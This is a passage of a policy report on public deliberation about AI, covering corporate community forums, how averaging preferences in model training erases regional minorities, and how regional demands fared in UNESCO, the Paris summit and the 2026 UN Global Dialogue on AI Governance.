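| Let people use chatbots in any legal way, informed or not | 64% | 47% | 48% | 42% |

Brazilians favoured the first proposal by 65% to 20%, while Germans opposed it by 50% to 32%. A pooled result would be about 49% in favour, which would hide this difference and suggest an evenly divided public.

Part of that gap probably comes from who took part. Before the event, German participants rated the proposal 4.0 on average and Brazilian participants rated it 7.0, a gap of 3.0 points. The German and Brazilian control groups rated it 5.0 and 7.1, a gap of 2.1 points.

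The Brazilian answer on perspectives is harder to interpret. Most large chatbots come from the United States, so the proposal would mainly bring Brazilians American perspectives. Perhaps they wanted that, or perhaps some of them thought the proposal meant the user's own country. The 2023 results don't show which explanation is right, because Chang and colleagues left most of the participants' reasoning to later reports.

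Meta's announcement, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024), left out all these differences. Broxmeyer wrote that most participants would let chatbots use past conversations if people are informed, and that agreement rose as a result of the deliberations. Agreement rose in Spain and the United States but fell slightly in Brazil and Germany, and only Spain's average rating rose significantly more than its control group's. Broxmeyer also wrote that perspectives changed by as much as 20.5%, "often toward consensus", but the largest rise in support for any proposal in the country results was 16 points. The 20.5 figure matches the largest gain on a factual quiz question, about what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, so it probably measures learning rather than changes of opinion.

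Meta says in *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* that the results guided its user notifications, approach to chatbot memory and choice of a more neutral default. It reports an "overwhelming consensus" on using past conversations when users know about it. Support ranged from 74% to 84%, so this is only a mild exaggeration, but about one in seven Germans and Americans objected. The page doesn't mention the split over online activity or list any result that Meta decided not to follow, so readers can't tell whether the German objection had any effect.

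Chang and colleagues' claim that the results apply to each country's general population is too strong. About a third of the people YouGov interviewed were interested in taking part, and 39% of those invited came, which suggests only about 13% of people approached would attend. YouGov weighted the samples by age, gender and education, but not by interest in AI. In the US sample, 60% had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. When the Pew Research Center surveyed US adults four months later, 23% had ever used ChatGPT. Some participants had tried a chatbot only because of the invitation, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

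### The forums of 2024 and 2025

The 2024 forum moved to five countries outside Europe and North America. According to Stanford FSI, participants discussed 19 proposals in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic. Indians who spoke only Tamil or Bengali, and Nigerians who spoke only Hausa, therefore could not take part.

A later report by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) compares, across three years of forums, the share of participants who think AI has a positive impact on their lives.

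| Year | Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 78% | 82% |
| 2023 | Spain | 66% | 75% |
| 2023 | Germany | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | United States | 50% | 54% |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77% | 89% |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76% | 88% |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 76% | 84% |
| 2024 | India | 71% | 83% |
| 2024 | South Africa | 63% | 64% |
| 2025 | United States | 38% | 47% |

South Africans were 25 points less positive than Nigerians after deliberating, and the discussions barely changed their minds. A single figure for "Africa" or "the Global South" would hide both facts. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's announcement, *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, also left them out. It reported that "participants" supported agents that remember conversations, adapt to local culture and respond to emotional cues, but did not name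 any country where support was higher or lower.

The same announcement promised that Meta would disclose more about how it uses the results, and that Stanford would hold calls to tell past participants about this. Meta updated its page on the 2024 forum in March 2026, but the page still lists only findings. On its general page about the forums, Meta says that acting on public input can take time. Its example is a tool that detects speech and mutes it automatically, which Meta added after an earlier forum on bullying in virtual worlds.

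In November 2025 Stanford brought together Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal for a forum on AI agents. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the topics came from "complex questions the AI industry is considering". Choosing topics this way makes the results useful to the companies but assumes they will build agents. Academics and civil-society groups checked the briefing materials for balance.

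Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. In both India and the United States, they preferred culturally tailored agents to standardised ones. They also wanted agents to ask users about their preferences instead of inferring them from location or language. Neither Meta's report nor Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* gives percentages for either country, although there were only two to report. The company statements in Stanford's article are positive but make no specific commitments. Cohere said the results underscored its existing priorities.

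Meta held a separate forum on AI glasses in the same month, also in India and the United States. Stanford published a report on the American results alone. This keeps the American result intact, but readers have to find the Indian figures elsewhere to compare the two countries.

### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that gathers public views on AI, covers far more countries in much less depth. Sessions last 15 minutes to an hour, so they are closer to a survey than to a weekend of discussion. Its *Global Dialogues* invites AI companies, governments and campaign groups to submit questions, and asks organisations to become a "committed audience" by promising to take the results into account.

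The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports on the sixth round, which asked about AI agents. Around eight in ten participants preferred agents that ask permission in high-stakes situations, even if this makes them slower. Unlike the company announcements, the article has a section on regional differences. Asians had relatively high trust in AI companies (about one in three trusted them) and less confidence in government. Europeans showed the opposite pattern, while people in Africa and the Middle East had moderate trust in AI and strongly wanted human oversight.

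These regional labels are too broad to guide policy. Confidence in government is low across Asia as a whole, but Singaporeans and Indonesians place high trust in their governments to regulate AI. These findings come from different questions, but Asian countries also differ from one another. A single round is too small to give useful percentages for each country, because the Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,000 people from around 70 countries, or about 14 per country. Organisers could combine several rounds that asked the same question, and so could other researchers, since the project publishes its data.

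It is harder to trace what companies did with the results. The project says its findings informed the industry-wide forum, but it doesn't name any decision that changed because of them.

### OpenAI's public input on its Model Spec

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a document called the Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. In 2025 it compared this document with the preferences of about 1,000 people, about a third of whom lived in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

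OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company selected prompts on sensitive subjects and generated four answers to each. Participants ranked the answers and explained their rankings. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by how well they followed the Model Spec, and OpenAI examined where the two rankings differed. It then drafted changes to the Spec and put them through internal review.

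On average, people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. OpenAI didn't publish this figure by country, so agreement could vary widely between countries. If Americans agreed 90% of the time and everyone else 75%, the average would still be 80%. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. Views on all of these probably vary by region.

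OpenAI was more open than Meta about what it refused. It declined to allow tailored political content and postponed a decision on erotica for adults, according to a summary by LLMBase, an AI news site. OpenAI explains that participants judged individual answers and didn't have to consider wider risks, such as mass political persuasion. It also admits that it never asked participants whether the final changes reflected what they meant. The project focused on preferences shared across the whole group and left disagreement, including "cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone", to future research.

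A dataset that OpenAI released in January 2026 includes some of that disagreement. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 prompts. The full version keeps criteria that contradict each other. The core version keeps at most four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

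One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full version, one criterion calls for Islamic context to explain why people practise and accept it, while another calls for leaving out moral and religious commentary. The core version calls for a neutral tone, cited economic advantages, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. It leaves out the religious context, which could matter a great deal to a reader in Senegal.

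The usual quality check would not reveal this loss, because a summary can drop minority criteria and still match the crowd's average ranking. In a follow-up study, the full version put two answers in the same order as that ranking 75% of the time, and the core version did so 76% of the time. Each prompt also had only about 17 participants. If a third were American, the other 18 countries would have about 11 people between them, too few to show whether a criterion was common in any one country.

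### Anthropic's single-country contrast

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered 1,000 people to draft a constitution of principles for AI, Tech Policy Press reports. The participants, all Americans, wrote statements and voted on them in Polis, which found two opinion groups. Anthropic kept the statements with broad support in both groups and left out the divisive ones.

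Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. It was less biased on a standard test of social stereotypes than a model trained on the company's own principles, and about as capable. In 2024 Anthropic added one of these principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. This effect was small, but easier to trace than the effects of most of the multi-country forums.

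Because everyone lived in the same country, the exercise avoided most problems of translation and regional weighting. But it can't show what Nigerians or Germans would have written.

### Regional differences in values and risk priorities

The 2023 forum provides the clearest deliberative evidence on risks. Participants said whether they agreed with statements about chatbots, including five about possible harms.

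| Share agreeing after deliberation | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots may misunderstand questions or give wrong answers | 50% | 78% | 69% | 74% |
| Chatbots raise concerns about privacy and data security | 66% | 69% | 74% | 73% |
| Chatbots replicate biases in their training data | 51% | 60% | 64% | 69% |
| Students will lose their ability to think critically | 53% | 59% | 65% | 62% |
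| Chatbots increase the spread of fake news | 32% | 58% | 43% | 50% |

People everywhere worried about privacy, while Germans worried far more than Brazilians about wrong answers and fake news. But people can believe a harm exists without wanting governments to deal with it first. None of the statements mentioned weapons, unemployment or loss of control over AI, so the results don't show how people in these countries would rank those risks.

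Evidence on values is similar. Most participants in all four countries accepted that chatbots could draw on the views of a user's national organisations, provided those views respected human rights and did not marginalise anyone. Support ranged from 61% in Brazil to 70% in Germany, but fell to between 30% and 44% without this condition. At least 73% in each country also wanted chatbots to stick to friendly conversation and avoid romance. *Deliberating AI in India* (Serban) found that Indian participants were least excited about using AI for social interaction.

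Brazilians were the most positive group in the 2023 forum, but in the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in Brazil, Italy and the United States were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% in South Korea. People may benefit from chatbots and still worry about AI in general, and opinion may have changed in two years. The forum also recruited its Brazilian participants from an online panel, and their average age was 39. A company that relied only on the forum could easily underestimate concern in Brazil.

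The evidence for a general divide between rich and poor countries is weaker. An entry in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues Challenge*, a contest for projects using its data, found that developed countries focus on AI ethics and developing ones on economic concerns. This is a plausible hypothesis, but both groups contain countries that disagree. Differences in how people use rating scales could also explain some of the gap in any of these comparisons. The forums published separate results for each country without testing whether their questions worked the same way in every language.

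### What averaging does to a model

Companies can use people's preferences to train a model as well as to write its rules. A common method starts with a reward model, a program that learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ₐ − *r*_b))

Suppose 80% of 500 participants in North, 75% of 300 in East and 20% of 200 in South prefer A to B. Overall, 66.5% prefer A. A reward model trained without participants' regions fits these preferences best by scoring A 0.69 higher than B, because ln(0.665 / 0.335) = 0.69. It would learn the same difference if 66.5% of participants in every region preferred A.

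The next step makes this worse by training the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, subject to a limit on how far it may move from its original behaviour. If it originally gave A and B equally often, the odds of A after ideal training are e^(0.69/β) to 1, where β sets the strength of the limit. With β = 0.1, a typical value, the odds are about 1,000 to 1. So a two-thirds majority preference becomes an answer the chatbot gives 99.9% of the time, and the 160 people in South who preferred B almost never see it.

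Some views are lost before anyone trains a reward model, because participants can't show that they want something else if all the answers on offer are similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* compared the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries with the answers of 21 language models and found much more variation among the people. The study recommends generating answers that deliberately differ, and found that simple prompts to do this greatly improved learning of diverse preferences. OpenAI similarly generated answers to represent different opinions.

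Covering more countries would also help correct models' lean towards Western values. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) turned a values survey from 92 countries into synthetic examples of preferred and rejected answers. The survey covers many more countries than any of the forums, but its respondents never saw the answers, so the examples depend on a model's interpretation of what they would have liked.

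### Alternatives to the average

**Separate reward models** would preserve the difference between regions. A model trained only on data from South would score A 1.39 lower than B and steer the chatbot towards B. This approach needs enough participants in each region. The original problem would also remain within each region, because the one in five people in South who preferred A would almost never see it.

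**A rule protecting the worst-off group** scores each answer by its approval in the group that likes it least, as some organisers do when they select statements. The rule works well when some answer has solid support in every region. When none does, it may choose an answer that nobody likes much, and a small group whose ratings are mostly noise can decide the result. It also protects only the groups that the company defined.

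**Variable defaults** let a chatbot behave differently for different people. OpenAI writes that future work could define several defaults, each reflecting a different set of values. A company could assign them by region or let users choose.

The 2023 forum gives a rough idea of what each approach would achieve. The table shows how many people favour each policy, based on the question about online activity and averaged over the four countries. For the policy of never using online activity, the figure is how many people opposed using it.

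| Policy on using online activity | Average share in favour |
|---|---|
| Never | 33% |
| Always | 50% |
| Never in Germany, always in the other three countries | 54% |
| Only with the user's permission | 73% |

National defaults would help only slightly, because people within each country disagreed. Permission was the more popular policy in all four countries, including Germany. This result comes from only one question, and people could favour more than one proposal, but it suggests that before dividing users by region, companies should look for an option that lets individuals decide.

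### The case for and against regional defaults

Regional defaults still have advantages. Many people never change their settings, so a default that suits most of them matters more than a choice of settings. A chatbot that follows one country's manners may seem rude or evasive in another. Participants in the 2024 and 2025 forums also preferred culturally tailored agents, so a single global default would ignore one of the clearest results.

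But the 2025 participants wanted agents to ask people rather than guess from their location. Location is a poor guide to the values of migrants, religious minorities or anyone who disagrees with their neighbours. A default based on the local majority's view would make that view seem normal to every user, and dissenters would have to opt out. In the Senegalese example, a chatbot that followed local custom by default might stop mentioning the drawbacks of polygyny for women, including to women deciding whether to accept it.

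Governments could exploit regional defaults too. Once a company accepts that answers should vary by country, officials can demand answers that omit criticism of them and claim this reflects local culture. The results on national organisations suggest that majorities in all four countries would let local perspectives shape answers unless those perspectives conflict with human rights or marginalise a group. Someone still has to decide when that limit applies, and a company may hesitate to enforce it against the government of a large market.

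User choice can't settle every case, because some uses of AI affect people other than the user. For example, people recorded by someone wearing AI glasses didn't choose the wearer's settings. In the 2025 forum on AI glasses, 80% of US participants wanted workplaces and schools to decide how people may use the glasses there, while 49% would leave it to individuals. For uses like these, a region or institution may need a common rule. The company can still protect local minorities by publishing how many people in the region wanted a different rule and why, and by asking them again when it reviews the rule.

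## Carrying regional results into intergovernmental AI policy

Governments that want a common policy have to agree on a text, so negotiators can still drop a regional position that got through voting and drafting. A company can act on a consultation without such an agreement, by changing its own product.

### What the climate consultations achieved

World Wide Views was much more closely tied to the UN climate negotiations in 2015 than in 2009, when it had no official link to the summit. In 2015 the secretariat of the UN climate convention was one of its initiators, and participants voted while delegates were meeting in Bonn, six months before the Paris summit.

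It is hard to show that either round changed anything. In 2009, 91% of participants thought a deal was urgent, but the summit only took note of a non-binding accord. The Paris Agreement contains a long-term emissions goal, which 97% of participants wanted in 2015, but versions of that goal were already in the negotiating text in February 2015, four months before participants voted. Governments also rejected some popular demands. Binding short-term national goals had 71% support, but the agreement requires countries only to submit targets, not to meet them.

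The agreement doesn't mention past emissions either, although participants in Uganda, Iran and Brazil had put them first. Rich countries had resisted the idea for years, so a better summary of the 2015 vote probably wouldn't have got it into the agreement, but it would have given Ugandan delegates something to quote.

Evaluators have measured the events more thoroughly than their effects on governments. The Stuttgart team relied on questionnaires from participants, who could judge the event but couldn't know what delegates did with the results. To measure uptake, evaluators would need to find a clause that entered the drafts only after delegates had seen the results, then ask whoever proposed it why they did so. Even this would miss slower effects, such as an official later setting up a national consultation.

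Recipients of the 2015 World Wide Views report had to go online to see regional results, because the report itself named only some national exceptions. Some national teams also took their local recommendations to policymakers at home. This is a better way to get dissenting views read, because a Ugandan minister, for example, has an obvious reason to read what Ugandans said.

The Global Assembly gave its recipients no such detail. Its interim declaration, which had no breakdown by country, reached the Glasgow summit the day after it opened, when most governments had already settled their positions. The final version came five weeks after the summit closed. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, praised the assembly, but nobody had promised to respond to it.

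### UNESCO in 2020 and Paris in 2025

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, consulted people on its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence while it could still change the text. A group of 24 experts wrote the first draft in spring 2020. That summer, UNESCO invited comments online and held virtual meetings for each world region. Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and the Algora Lab at the University of Montreal ran deliberation workshops on the draft with several hundred people in about 25 countries. The experts revised the text by September. Governments negotiated it in 2021 and adopted it that November.

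A position with regional roots can soften before a text is adopted. The September 2020 draft listed "living in harmony and peace" among its values. Harmony is central to Confucian ethics, and the draft's idea that every person belongs to a greater whole resembles ubuntu, a southern African ethic of interdependence. The adopted text kept the idea of a greater whole but replaced the phrase about harmony with "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies".

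The change came after the regional meetings and the workshops, so government negotiators probably made it. The Recommendation doesn't explain the change. Some delegations may have associated "harmony" with the Chinese government's slogan of a "harmonious society", but that is a guess.

Other concerns survived in the adopted text, which repeatedly mentions the needs of the least developed countries and small island states and makes a flourishing environment one of its values. But the experts' first draft already covered the environment, so we can't credit the consultations with that. The Recommendation attributes no clause to a region and records no dissent, as is normal for a text of this kind. To trace a point from a workshop to the final wording, a reader would need a separate table showing each proposal and what the drafters did with it.

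France consulted the public before it hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. More than 10,000 people took part online, and the organisers separately consulted more than 200 experts and organisations. Anyone could join online, so those results describe the people who heard about the consultation and were interested, and can't show what a region thinks. The summit's final statement called for AI that is inclusive, sustainable and safe. Almost any consultation would have supported such general aims, so it is impossible to tell from the statement whether this one influenced it.

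The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the statement. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Consultation participants who disagreed with the statement had no comparable way to record their objections.

### Who could speak in Geneva

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought governments and organisations together in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was not a citizen deliberation, but its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, also had to turn hundreds of positions into one document.

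The General Assembly created the Dialogue by consensus in August 2025. However, *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the United States objected at a Security Council debate the day before the launch.

The United Nations says preparations took eight months and included thematic, regional and virtual consultations. Governments, companies, civil-society groups and individuals from every UN regional group sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. The news site IT-Online reported "consensus" that the process should continue after July, because more than 500 submissions had asked for this. That is only about a third of the total, so it doesn't establish a consensus, although the other contributors may well have agreed.

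The General Assembly's resolution listed seven topics, which the organisers grouped into four themes:

- **Opportunities and implications:** the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects of AI.
- **AI divides:** skills, computing power and access in developing countries, along with open-source software and open models.
- **Safe, secure and trustworthy AI:** safety, and how well different countries' rules work together.
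- **Human rights:** transparency, accountability and human oversight.

None of these covers the environment. However, the form for written submissions asked whether the themes had missed anything, an open question of the kind the 2015 climate ballot lacked. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition of civil-society groups working for people in developing countries, used that question in its submission, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), to raise AI's ecological harm, its effects on women, and international rules on trade and tax.

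At the meeting, each thematic session began with a discussion, followed by remarks from states and other participants who had registered to speak. Governments also had their own segment for national statements. The list of speakers was so long that it ran into the second day. At the end, one co-chair hoped for more time to hear everyone, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

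More than 4,200 people registered for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance and about 3,000 took part, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil-society coalitions wrote that women and Indigenous peoples had too small a role and that governments and other participants had few chances to engage with each other directly. The coalitions asked for visa help for people from developing countries and at least two weeks' notice when organisers change a panel. Before the meeting, the Global Digital Justice Forum had wanted at least half the time to go to participants from outside government.

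### What the co-chairs reported

In the closing session, one of the co-chairs promised that their summary would reflect "both the convergence and the diversity of views expressed". The 18-page document appeared on 8 September, two months after the meeting. It identifies four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page by the UN's digital technology office, sets out:

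1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills affect which countries can benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
3. Human rights, and in particular the protection of children, must be considered throughout the life of an AI system.
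4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a platform for working together.

These resemble bridging statements, since almost every delegation could accept them. Inviting everyone partly explains this. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes a tension between the inclusiveness that gives the UN legitimacy and the difficulty of agreeing on anything substantial.

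The co-chairs wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". They didn't say what the opposing positions were, how many governments held each one, which regions those governments came from, or why they disagreed.

*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, compares what the national statements said about human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI "grounded in international human rights law". The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, didn't mention human rights, and neither did Japan or Türkiye.

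Silence on human rights is weak evidence of opposition, because the resolution that created the Dialogue lists them as a topic and a delegation with a few minutes to speak may prefer to use the time on something else. But the co-chairs' wording, that human rights must be "considered", is weaker than what the EU, Australia and Uruguay asked for. It covers what nearly everyone could accept and leaves out the dispute over how much legal weight human rights should have.

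Uruguay is a member of the Group of 77, but the bloc's statement did not show Uruguay's position, which became visible because Uruguay also spoke for itself. The split also doesn't match the divide between rich and poor countries, since Japan was silent while Uruguay spoke. A summary that contrasted "developed" with "developing" countries would have misreported both countries.

### What happened to the regional demands

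The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, both networks of civil-society groups from developing countries, set out their demands in the spring. The Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asked for agreed definitions of "red lines", meaning uses of AI that nobody should permit. The two networks' *Joint statement* (2026), issued three days before the meeting, argues that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy" because developing countries supply labour, minerals, energy and water for AI while a few American and Chinese companies control it.

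"Common but differentiated responsibilities" is a principle from climate treaties that all countries share a duty but some should do more. The forum wants to use it to redress long-term harm that the digital economy has done to developing countries. The networks also demand a public computing facility. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) describes this as a network of research centres, linked by a central hub, for researchers from developing countries to use.

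The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, argued in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026) that access to AI without the capability to use it "does not amount to inclusion". In *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026), Research ICT Africa urged African delegations to insist on the African Union's AI strategy as their common reference point. It warned that African states would otherwise keep negotiating one by one with more powerful blocs.

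The table compares these positions with the four areas of convergence.

| Position | Who held it | In the areas of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Build capacity as well as access | South Centre | Kept, in similar words |
| International public funding and shared computing power | Both civil-society networks | Softened to "sustained investment", with no payer or mechanism |
| African Union strategy as a reference point | Research ICT Africa | Softened to coherence among "existing initiatives" |
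| Common but differentiated responsibilities | Both networks | Missing |
| Red lines or a moratorium on high-risk uses | Both networks | Missing |
| A precautionary approach to developing AI | Both networks | Missing |
| Limits on environmental damage | Both networks | Missing |

The demands that remained were for more of something that few governments oppose, while those left out would have required somebody to pay, stop doing something or accept blame. We would expect this from a search for common ground, and it doesn't prove that the co-chairs disliked the missing demands.

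The areas of convergence don't explain any of the omissions. Most of the omitted demands can't have arrived too late, because the networks' written submissions date from 30 April and 7 May. The five coalitions also repeated several of the demands on 31 July, more than five weeks before the summary appeared. The most likely explanation is that governments disagreed. Rich countries, for example, have an obvious reason to oppose a principle that would make them pay more.

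The absence of red lines is more surprising. UNESCO's members had already agreed in 2021 that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, although the United States was not a member at the time. The five coalitions asked the co-chairs to name both uses, along with others such as AI systems that help people make biological weapons. Governments may have objected to particular items, or to the Dialogue drawing up such a list at all. The summary could have stated in one sentence how many governments supported red lines. Researchers would now have to count them from the national statements, which are online.

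Environmental sustainability was apparently dropped as a theme between July and September. In the closing session, one of the co-chairs listed it among the themes common to the discussions and said it was not a side topic, but it is not among the four areas of convergence. The coalitions want the second Dialogue to make it a priority.

In the last plenary sessions, several speakers appeared to agree on technological independence but meant different things by it. A panellist on Latin America described sovereignty as a mix of national capability and regional cooperation. The head of Current AI, a nonprofit partnership, saw a consensus that AI must be "sovereign" and proposed combining open components from many countries. Russia offered to help other countries build models that respect their "cultural codes". The Global Digital Justice Forum wants peoples to be free to choose their own technology.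 A report of broad support for sovereignty would have treated these four positions as one.

The members of these networks are campaigners, so their submissions don't measure public opinion in developing countries. A farmer in Kenya, for example, may care less about a moratorium than about a cheap chatbot that understands Swahili. But the submissions are detailed, and anyone can compare them with the outcome. To address the problem it expected, the forum also asked the co-chairs to record points of agreement and disagreement under each theme, and to let a civil-society representative contribute to the drafting. If the co-chairs did both, readers would at least know which demands had met resistance.

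### The Citizens' Track and the second Dialogue

The proposed Citizens' Track would feed the conclusions of community assemblies into the Dialogue and the AI summits. Its campaigners want to include people who are neither officials nor members of an advocacy group. In *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Davies (2026) urged the UN to make use of people's desire around the world to be included in the debate.

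Elected governments can fairly object that they already represent their citizens, but a delegation presents one national position, so it can't also speak for a 40% minority that disagrees. The objection is weaker for unelected governments.

The Citizens' Track might also compete with civil-society groups for their limited time. A government that dislikes a demand for red lines could quote a community assembly that never discussed them. Organisers could reduce these risks by asking for a separate slot and publishing the questions each assembly answered.

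Assemblies will take place where somebody has the money and freedom to organise them. Countries with repressive governments will be missing or will send cautious results, so nobody should present the combined results as the view of the world's citizens. Someone also has to merge the results, as with the Global Assembly's community assemblies. Publishing each assembly's conclusions separately, with a short list of common points, would avoid much of the difficulty. It would also suit critics of global assemblies, such as Verhulst and Chwalisz.

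The next opportunity is the second Dialogue, which will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, started on 16 October 2026, 199 days before it opens. By comparison, the first co-chairs thanked members of their teams for 249 days of work.

The new co-chairs have a harder task. They must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, as the Center on International Cooperation explains. These will feed into a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital policy. The previous co-chairs could describe a disagreement in their own words, but now governments have to agree on the text, so any of them can object to the description. The easiest way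 to settle such an objection is to delete the description.

It would help if governments negotiated the common understandings and the co-chairs separately published a summary of differences on their own authority. The co-chairs did so in 2026, but this time the summary should include each side and its reasons. Another option is to list the points on which regions differ in an annex. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (January 2026) proposed that governments negotiate a framework with annexes instead of another declaration of principles.

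Community assemblies that report in May will be too late to influence the common understandings. Assemblies would need to report in the first weeks of 2027, while the co-chairs are still choosing themes, and few new ones could recruit people and finish that quickly. It is more realistic to use existing results for the second Dialogue and plan new assemblies for the Compact review or later.

### Terms to settle with a recipient

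Organisers have the most influence over a recipient before the deliberation, when a minister or co-chair still wants to be associated with it. They should agree on four things in writing with the recipient then.

The results need a named addressee who can reply, such as a co-chair or the official who leads a national delegation, rather than "the UN" or "world leaders". Organisers of a global deliberation probably need both, because a co-chair can explain where a point went in the text but can't promise that any country will act on it. A government can make that promise for itself, though it has no say over how the co-chairs describe other countries' views.

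Regional results have to reach the drafters before they begin writing. Organisers should ask when the first draft is due and plan backwards from that date, leaving time for translation and for each site to correct the summary. The Global Assembly delivered its results too late, whereas UNESCO's experts could still revise their draft after the workshops. Organisers should also ask for a second chance to comment during the negotiation, because that is when the word "harmony" disappeared.

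Recipients should get the results by region in the same document as the global findings, along with the reasons and minority views within each region. Delegates need to be able to find their own country within a minute or two. Recipients should also agree not to publish the global figure without the main exceptions. If organisers have to merge groups or withhold a location to protect participants, they should explain this to recipients in advance.

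The last term is a **written response that also answers the dissent**. Requiring reasons has precedents. In the German-speaking region of Belgium, the parliament has to discuss the recommendations of its permanent citizens' assembly and justify rejecting any of them. The Global Digital Justice Forum points to the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public participation in environmental decisions, which requires authorities to take due account of what the public said and publish the reasons for their decisions.

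A response can easily cover only the majority's recommendation. Suppose a recipient gets the invented results on whether developers may publish the weights of their AI models. It could welcome the 605 participants out of 1,000 who wanted independent testing first and stop there. A fuller response would look like this:

| Point in the results | What the recipient did | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
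| 605 of 1,000 participants want independent testing before release | Included it in the draft | Most participants in two of the three regions support it |
| 215 want free release, including 120 of 200 in South | Left it out | Most governments want a test first |
| 130 of the 215 would accept testing if South had its own centre and tests took at most 60 days | Included the centre but not the time limit | Some safety tests take longer than 60 days |

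The people in South didn't get what they voted for, but they can see that their condition about the testing centre had an effect. They can also dispute the reason for refusing the time limit, for example by asking which tests take longer. The organisers should send the response to every site in the local language and set a date, perhaps a year later, to check whether the centre exists.

Some recipients will refuse these terms. A co-chair may have no staff to write responses, and a government may not want to explain itself to foreigners. Organisers can then ask for less, such as a meeting with the drafters or a reply to the three largest dissenting groups. If the recipient refuses this too, organisers should say so in the invitation, so that people can decide whether to give up a weekend to take part. Organisers can still fill in the first two columns of the table themselves once the final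 text is public, and leave the third column empty.
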